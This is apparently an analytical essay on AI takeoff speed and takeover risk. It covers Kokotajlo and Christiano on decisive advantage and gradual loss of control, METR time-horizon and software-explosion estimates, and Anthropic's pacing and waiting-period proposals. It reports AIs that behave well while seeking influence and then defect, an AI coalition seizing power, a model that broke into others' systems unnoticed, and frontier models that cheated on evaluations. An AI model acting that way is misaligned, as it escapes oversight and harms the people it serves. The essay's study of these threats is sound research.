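Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single AI or AI project could become able to take over the world even if takeoff is gradual. Gradualists often assume that no AI could do this alone because its rivals would never be far behind. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's suggestion that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of one AI or project gaining this ability at 30% or more.

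His evidence came from military history, where a single warship of a new type could often defeat whole fleets of the old type. He thought that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. He expressed the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players, and a lead of 400 points means winning about 90% of the time. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was more than 400 points ahead of the whole world of thirty years earlier.

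If technology changed 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did before. Technology companies often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo thought a project could keep its lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everything others published. Spies and leaks would be a problem, but people and companies would not leak 10 times as fast just because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

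He later found a serious mistake in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo says he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project needs a thirty-year lead to win, and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year. It needs to be 3,000 ideas ahead, but it is only 300 ahead, which is a three-year lead. If everyone then discovers ideas 10 times as fast, a three-year lead is enough to win, but three years of progress is now 3,000 ideas. The project still has only a tenth of the lead it needs, and its rivals can catch up in less than four months.

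The leading project could accumulate more private discoveries, but this is difficult if most discoveries are public, because its rivals benefit from those too. Kokotajlo concluded that leads shrink automatically as progress speeds up, unless the leader is responsible for much of the progress. He still thought that a corporation doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

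Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war, but not that a company might. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could take it over from the inside, through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. AIs might already have taken over the company. So a slow takeoff doesn't rule out a single winner, but a lead of a few months is weak evidence that there will be one. Policy could also make large leads rarer. In "AI 2040", a plan Kokotajlo co-wrote, the United States and China are highly transparent about AI research to prevent a race, according to Lawfare. That transparency would make it harder to hoard discoveries.

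### Losing control without a takeover

By the time of his review, Kokotajlo thought that perhaps the most plausible disaster was a version of one Christiano described in 2019. In that scenario, AIs that seek influence behave well while it serves them. Then a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, causes some of them to fail or defect, which makes the shock worse and leads other AIs to do the same. Christiano called this a "correlated automation failure". It fits Carlsmith's case of many AIs that seek power separately within a short period.

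Christiano also described a slower route with no such moment. AIs become very good at achieving what people can measure, such as a low number of reported crimes, which isn't quite what people want. As AIs take over more of the work of companies and governments, human judgement has less and less effect on where society goes. In a later interview with AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". This would create a collective much more powerful than the people themselves. Eventually they couldn't undo it, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want them to.

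It is hard to identify a critical try in this story. Suppose that every year people hand over to AIs a tenth of the work they still do themselves. AIs do more than half of all work after seven years and about 90% after twenty-two. No year is very different from the one before, and in the early years people could still reverse what they had done, though this would get harder each year. They survive every mistake and may notice and understand many of them, but they gradually lose the control over events that they would need to try again.

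If people lose control in this way, they will have had and missed many chances to prevent it, not just one, although the loss could be just as permanent. At some point, the AIs would probably also become able to take over together. This could happen without anyone building an unusual new system, and people might not notice when it did.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson has kept his main position. According to the research group AI Impacts, he thought in September 2019 that the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones and that too many people who think seriously about the future were working on AI risk. The boom has since proved very different, but his case for institutions never depended on that forecast.

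*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a 2023 post by Hanson, quotes his prediction that at some time in the next few centuries the economy will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade. Hanson thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. If each correction took six months, a decade would allow twenty in a row.

He gave a fuller account in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He considers lawful capitalism the most likely future, with many organisations competing to supply AIs that customers can trust. He says the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a company's owners, which usually don't threaten the rest of the world. He put the chance of a FOOM disaster at much less than 1%.

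But Hanson grants that a coalition of AIs and their allies could start a "grabby" revolution, seizing other people's assets and leaving most humans dead or starving. Any group that believes it has a temporary majority of force might try this. For example, working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks fear of punishment and disapproval deters them more than kindness does. Those who start one such revolution also have to worry about becoming victims of the next.

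The comparison with retirees is less reassuring than it looks. Most workers have a personal reason to keep retirees safe because they expect to retire themselves, but AIs don't expect to become human. Hanson's coalition is very similar to Carlsmith's group of AIs that can coordinate, so Hanson and Yudkowsky now disagree mainly about how likely such a group is to act.

Hanson expects humans to lose influence even if no revolution happens. AIs may save more than people, produce more and protect their property better. They may also keep some of the benefits when they manage assets that their owners can't properly monitor, as human managers do. Hanson says the economics literature so far offers no support for the worry that this would get worse as AIs became more intelligent than their owners. He accepts that humans might end up comfortable but no longer central to running civilisation.

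He has also proposed applying liability to disasters after which nobody could sue, by making developers pay heavily for near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. This makes sense if near misses are common, but the charges would be enormous. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, extinction costs $80 quadrillion. With a hundred near misses for every extinction, a developer would have to pay $800 trillion for each near miss, several times the world's yearly output. A $100 billion insurance policy would cover the full charge only if there were about 800,000 near misses for every extinction. Smaller charges would still encourage caution and give insurers a reason to look for failures while people could still correct them.

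### Failures that happen together

How much safety many AIs provide depends on whether they go wrong independently. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, each with a 10% chance of being willing to join a takeover, and a takeover needs six of them to succeed. If the chances are independent, the chance that six or more are willing is only about 0.015%. If either all ten share the same flaw or none has it, the chance rises to 10%. Even a 2% chance that all ten share a flaw would add far more risk than independent failures do.

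Dung and Mai make the same point about layered safety techniques. Competing companies train AIs on similar data with similar methods, so the AIs may well make the same mistakes. For example, all the frontier models in AISI's July 2026 analysis tried to cheat, even though rival companies had built them. Competition between companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their AIs will fail independently.

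The claim that people must align the first dangerous AI or lose everything requires one AI to pull ahead, either through a long lead or because its copies act as one. If power is spread out, people could survive the first AI that tries to take over, learn from it and correct the others. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because there may be a first time when enough AIs could overpower humanity together, and people wouldn't get another try if that many turned against them at once. Before then, people can learn a lot from AIs that fail one at a time, including whether different AIs tend to have the same flaws.

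## What speed and AI-driven research still change

Even if the critical try is defined by how powerful the AI is, the speed of progress determines how much more capable AI becomes while researchers fix a problem, and therefore how well what they learned from it still applies when the fix is ready.

### How far ability moves during one correction

METR measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months and a correction takes c months, then during one correction the horizon grows by a factor of

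2^(c/d).

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gave METR's older estimate of d as 7 months and the then-current rate as about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Growth hadn't slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, again estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

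The table starts from 27 hours and keeps the six-month correction used so far. The one-month doubling is hypothetical.

| Doubling time | Growth during one correction | What a 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 49 hours, a little over a working week |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 86 hours, about two working weeks |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 1,728 hours, about 43 working weeks |

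In the last row, developers would be applying a lesson from an AI that does a few days' work to an AI that does most of a year's work.

Speed can also decide whether a fix arrives before the critical try. Suppose a model fails harmlessly, the fix takes six months, and an AI with three times the model's horizon could take over the world. If horizons double every seven months, that AI is about eleven months away, and developers finish the fix five months early. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it is 5.7 months away, and the fix comes about nine days late, even though the critical try happens at the same level of ability in both cases.

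Six months may be optimistic, since Anthropic took about seven months just to notice that Opus 4.6 had broken into other people's systems. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow nearly fourfold in seven months.

Only the ratio of c to d matters in this formula, so faster progress would do no harm if AI sped up corrections by the same factor. It might speed them up by less. Suppose a six-month correction consists of two months of research and four months of waiting for problems to appear in use and for people to agree on what to do. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the correction still takes 4.2 months. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.2-fold in that time, compared with 1.8-fold during a six-month correction at the old pace.

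Some evidence also suggests that AI is less useful for the research needed for a correction than for improving capabilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's employees considered none of the proposed evaluations useful. This weakness matters for corrections because developers rely on good evaluations to notice failures. It may not last, because METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

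### What task length leaves out

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2 to 30 minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time people needed, so recent doublings of the time horizon may be easier to compare than early ones.

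*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units like a thermometer's, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. A 64-fold increase in task length, or six doublings, doesn't make an AI 64 times as capable, let alone 64 times as dangerous. Some lessons might still hold after six doublings, and others might fail after a fraction of one.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, but all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, making it easy to train AI by rewarding correct answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the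 projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

This is a serious objection to treating the time horizon as a measure of general AI ability. It is less reassuring about safety, because some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, are also easy to check. An AI could therefore become very good at hacking while still being mediocre at running a research project.

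### When AI improves AI

The worry about recursive self-improvement is that the pace of AI progress would keep rising. A faster trend might not mean this, since progress could continue at the new pace without accelerating further. Yudkowsky's 2008 growth equations did not include measured returns, which later researchers have tried to estimate.

Much of this work concerns a "software intelligence explosion", runaway progress in the methods for training and running AI that would need no extra chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that this is plausible once AI can do AI research by itself. They published it with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

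The key parameter is r, the return to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes software about 41% more efficient.

Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. Let S be software efficiency and R the total research so far. In suitable units,

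dR/dt = S and S = R^r.

Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(1/S) dS/dt = r S^(1 − 1/r).

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is less than 1, the growth rate falls, even though AI is doing all the work. In each case, a doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

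*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, another Forethought paper from 2025, uses a range for r of about 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes. The table shows how much they differ if the first doubling of efficiency takes two months, a figure chosen for illustration. Five doublings are a 32-fold increase.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first five doublings | Time for the next five |
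|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 16 years | About 3,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.3 times | 20 months | 7 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 8 months | 4.5 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 4.7 months | 12 days |

The Forethought model's two other main parameters are how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Those limits are why the growth would not continue to infinity. The paper's best guess is that an explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, but probably not more than ten.

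Software efficiency rises without a jump in every curve in the table. With r at 1.2, however, the second 32-fold increase is over before a six-month correction could be finished. Much of the older debate contrasted a sudden leap with gradual progress and left out progress that is continuous but this fast. Even if gradualists are right that each AI will closely resemble its predecessor, people may not have time to learn from the predecessor.

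### The bottleneck objection

Researchers have to test their ideas, and AI experiments need a lot of computing power. A million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. New models also take months to train from scratch.

The shortage of chips could keep progress from accelerating. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments, so that both matter equally. If labour doubles and computing power stays fixed, effort rises by a factor of only √2. This halves the effective r, so an r of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and progress slows. An explosion would then require an r above 2.

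But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs double together and r is back at 1.2. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the compute needed per experiment falls as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows. Eth and Davidson think it might, and they think training runs could also get shorter as methods improve. The objection is much stronger if useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

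Slow training limits how often the self-improvement loop can repeat, but it also makes each model less like the one before, so lessons may transfer less well. For example, if research methods double in efficiency every month and each model takes three months to train, each model will be built with methods eight times as efficient as those behind the last.

The evidence on r isn't strong enough to settle any of this. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same estimates, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified. It finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration, and recommends targeted experiments. A commenter on the post would rather study what prevents AI from automating particular research tasks, such as its need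 for a lot of training data.

Even if a software explosion fizzled out, progress could still speed up by other means. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe feedback loops in which AI also improves chip design and eventually chip production. These would start more gradually but could still become very fast. They would probably also spread power across many countries and industries, because no single company makes everything such a loop needs. A software explosion could happen mostly inside one company, which would be closer to the local takeoff that Yudkowsky expected in 2008.

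### What METR found at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR based the published part of its case mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores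 were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

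Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on the dispute about r, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, though Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

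A doubled pace implies that Anthropic's researchers are working much more than twice as fast, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument goes as follows:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because better methods get more out of that power. Call the two growth rates a and b.
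2. Overall progress has doubled from a + b to 2(a + b), but a hasn't sped up. Better methods must therefore contribute 2(a + b) − a, or a + 2b.
3. That is 2 + a/b times their old contribution. If a is between half of b and all of b, methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
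4. If methods depend equally on labour and experiments, and experiments haven't increased any faster, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
5. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the true figure today may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is strikingly close to the result. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and different assumptions in the fourth step would change the result greatly.

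The finding that the pace has doubled also doesn't imply that it will double again. Progress could stay at the new pace if AI's growing contribution only offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, or it could slow down. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress is weak evidence for that extrapolation, but it does show that AI now contributes enough to AI research to matter, which nobody could have shown in the 2008 debate.

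### A threshold based on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause.

In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

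In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, almost four months passed before Anthropic said so. Time horizons more than double in that period if they double every 3.6 months.

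A threshold that counts expected progress is therefore sensible. If a company waits until it has observed a dramatic acceleration, measured it and agreed on what the measurements mean, it will have used up part of the time it needed to respond. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations, especially when it keeps the supporting evidence secret.

### Pacing as a way to buy time

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AIs above a specified ability level. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

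Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In the terms used here, he wanted to increase d because he couldn't reduce c quickly enough. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. At six months per correction, that would allow two to four more corrections in a row.

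In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation. He still rejected a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he wanted a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models' capabilities. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

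Anthropic has begun a smaller version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on improving capabilities. It has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

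Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that he described the waiting period as a "control rod" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor may be a better comparison. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each neutron leads to fewer new ones. A waiting period makes each round of improvement take longer, as delayed neutrons do for each round of a chain reaction, but it doesn't reduce the improvement that each model makes possible.

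Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is 60 days ahead has a horizon about 1.5 times as long. Researchers who wait 60 days for it lose something, but not much. With a 14-day wait, the gap is only about 9%.

A fixed wait would matter more if progress accelerated. If the doubling time were one month, a 60-day wait would produce an almost fourfold gap. A wait would also keep the equation for a software explosion from reaching infinity in a finite time, because all the research in any 60-day period would depend on models that existed when the period began. Growth could still be far too fast for people to follow.

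### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated the effects with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. The table compares the median delays from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, with a six-month correction.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay | Share of one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
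| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | A third |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 58–83% |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 8% |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 15% |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 1–2% |

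The figures for the longer wait assume, generously, that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Using the same project's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. All these estimates are very uncertain, and because they share a forecasting model, they could all be wrong in the same way. But none of the estimated delays is close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for, or even long enough for one full correction.

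In the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks sets progress back by only a few days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts and make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the setback.

These measures have benefits beyond postponing powerful AI. Developers can spend six extra weeks on security and alignment, then use the results in a training run that starts later. The waiting period also comes at a useful point, when developers have a new model to study but haven't yet let it influence its successors. Anthropic's commitment, as worded, lets the company use the model for safety research immediately, so for two weeks its safety researchers could have a better assistant than its capabilities researchers. This would help most with faults that audits can find in two weeks, and very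 little with one like the Opus 4.6 incident, which went unnoticed for months.

Amodei argued that if Anthropic delayed much longer than six weeks, a less careful company might build the first dangerous AI. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this unacceptable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days, and only if no research happened during them. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its rivals do the same. Gould and Bostock's estimate suggests that the delay would, if anything, be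 shorter than 84 days.

Lifland is more positive about waiting periods, which he considers useful practice for stronger measures, but he wants longer ones. He also favours caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. If the bottleneck objection is right, these caps should be particularly effective, because they would restrict the experiments that AI researchers need most.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time people need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland believes this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The simple model of corrections gives his estimate some support. If failure is certain at the start and each correction removes 20% of the remaining risk, it takes eleven corrections to bring the risk below 10%. At six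 months each, they would take five and a half years.
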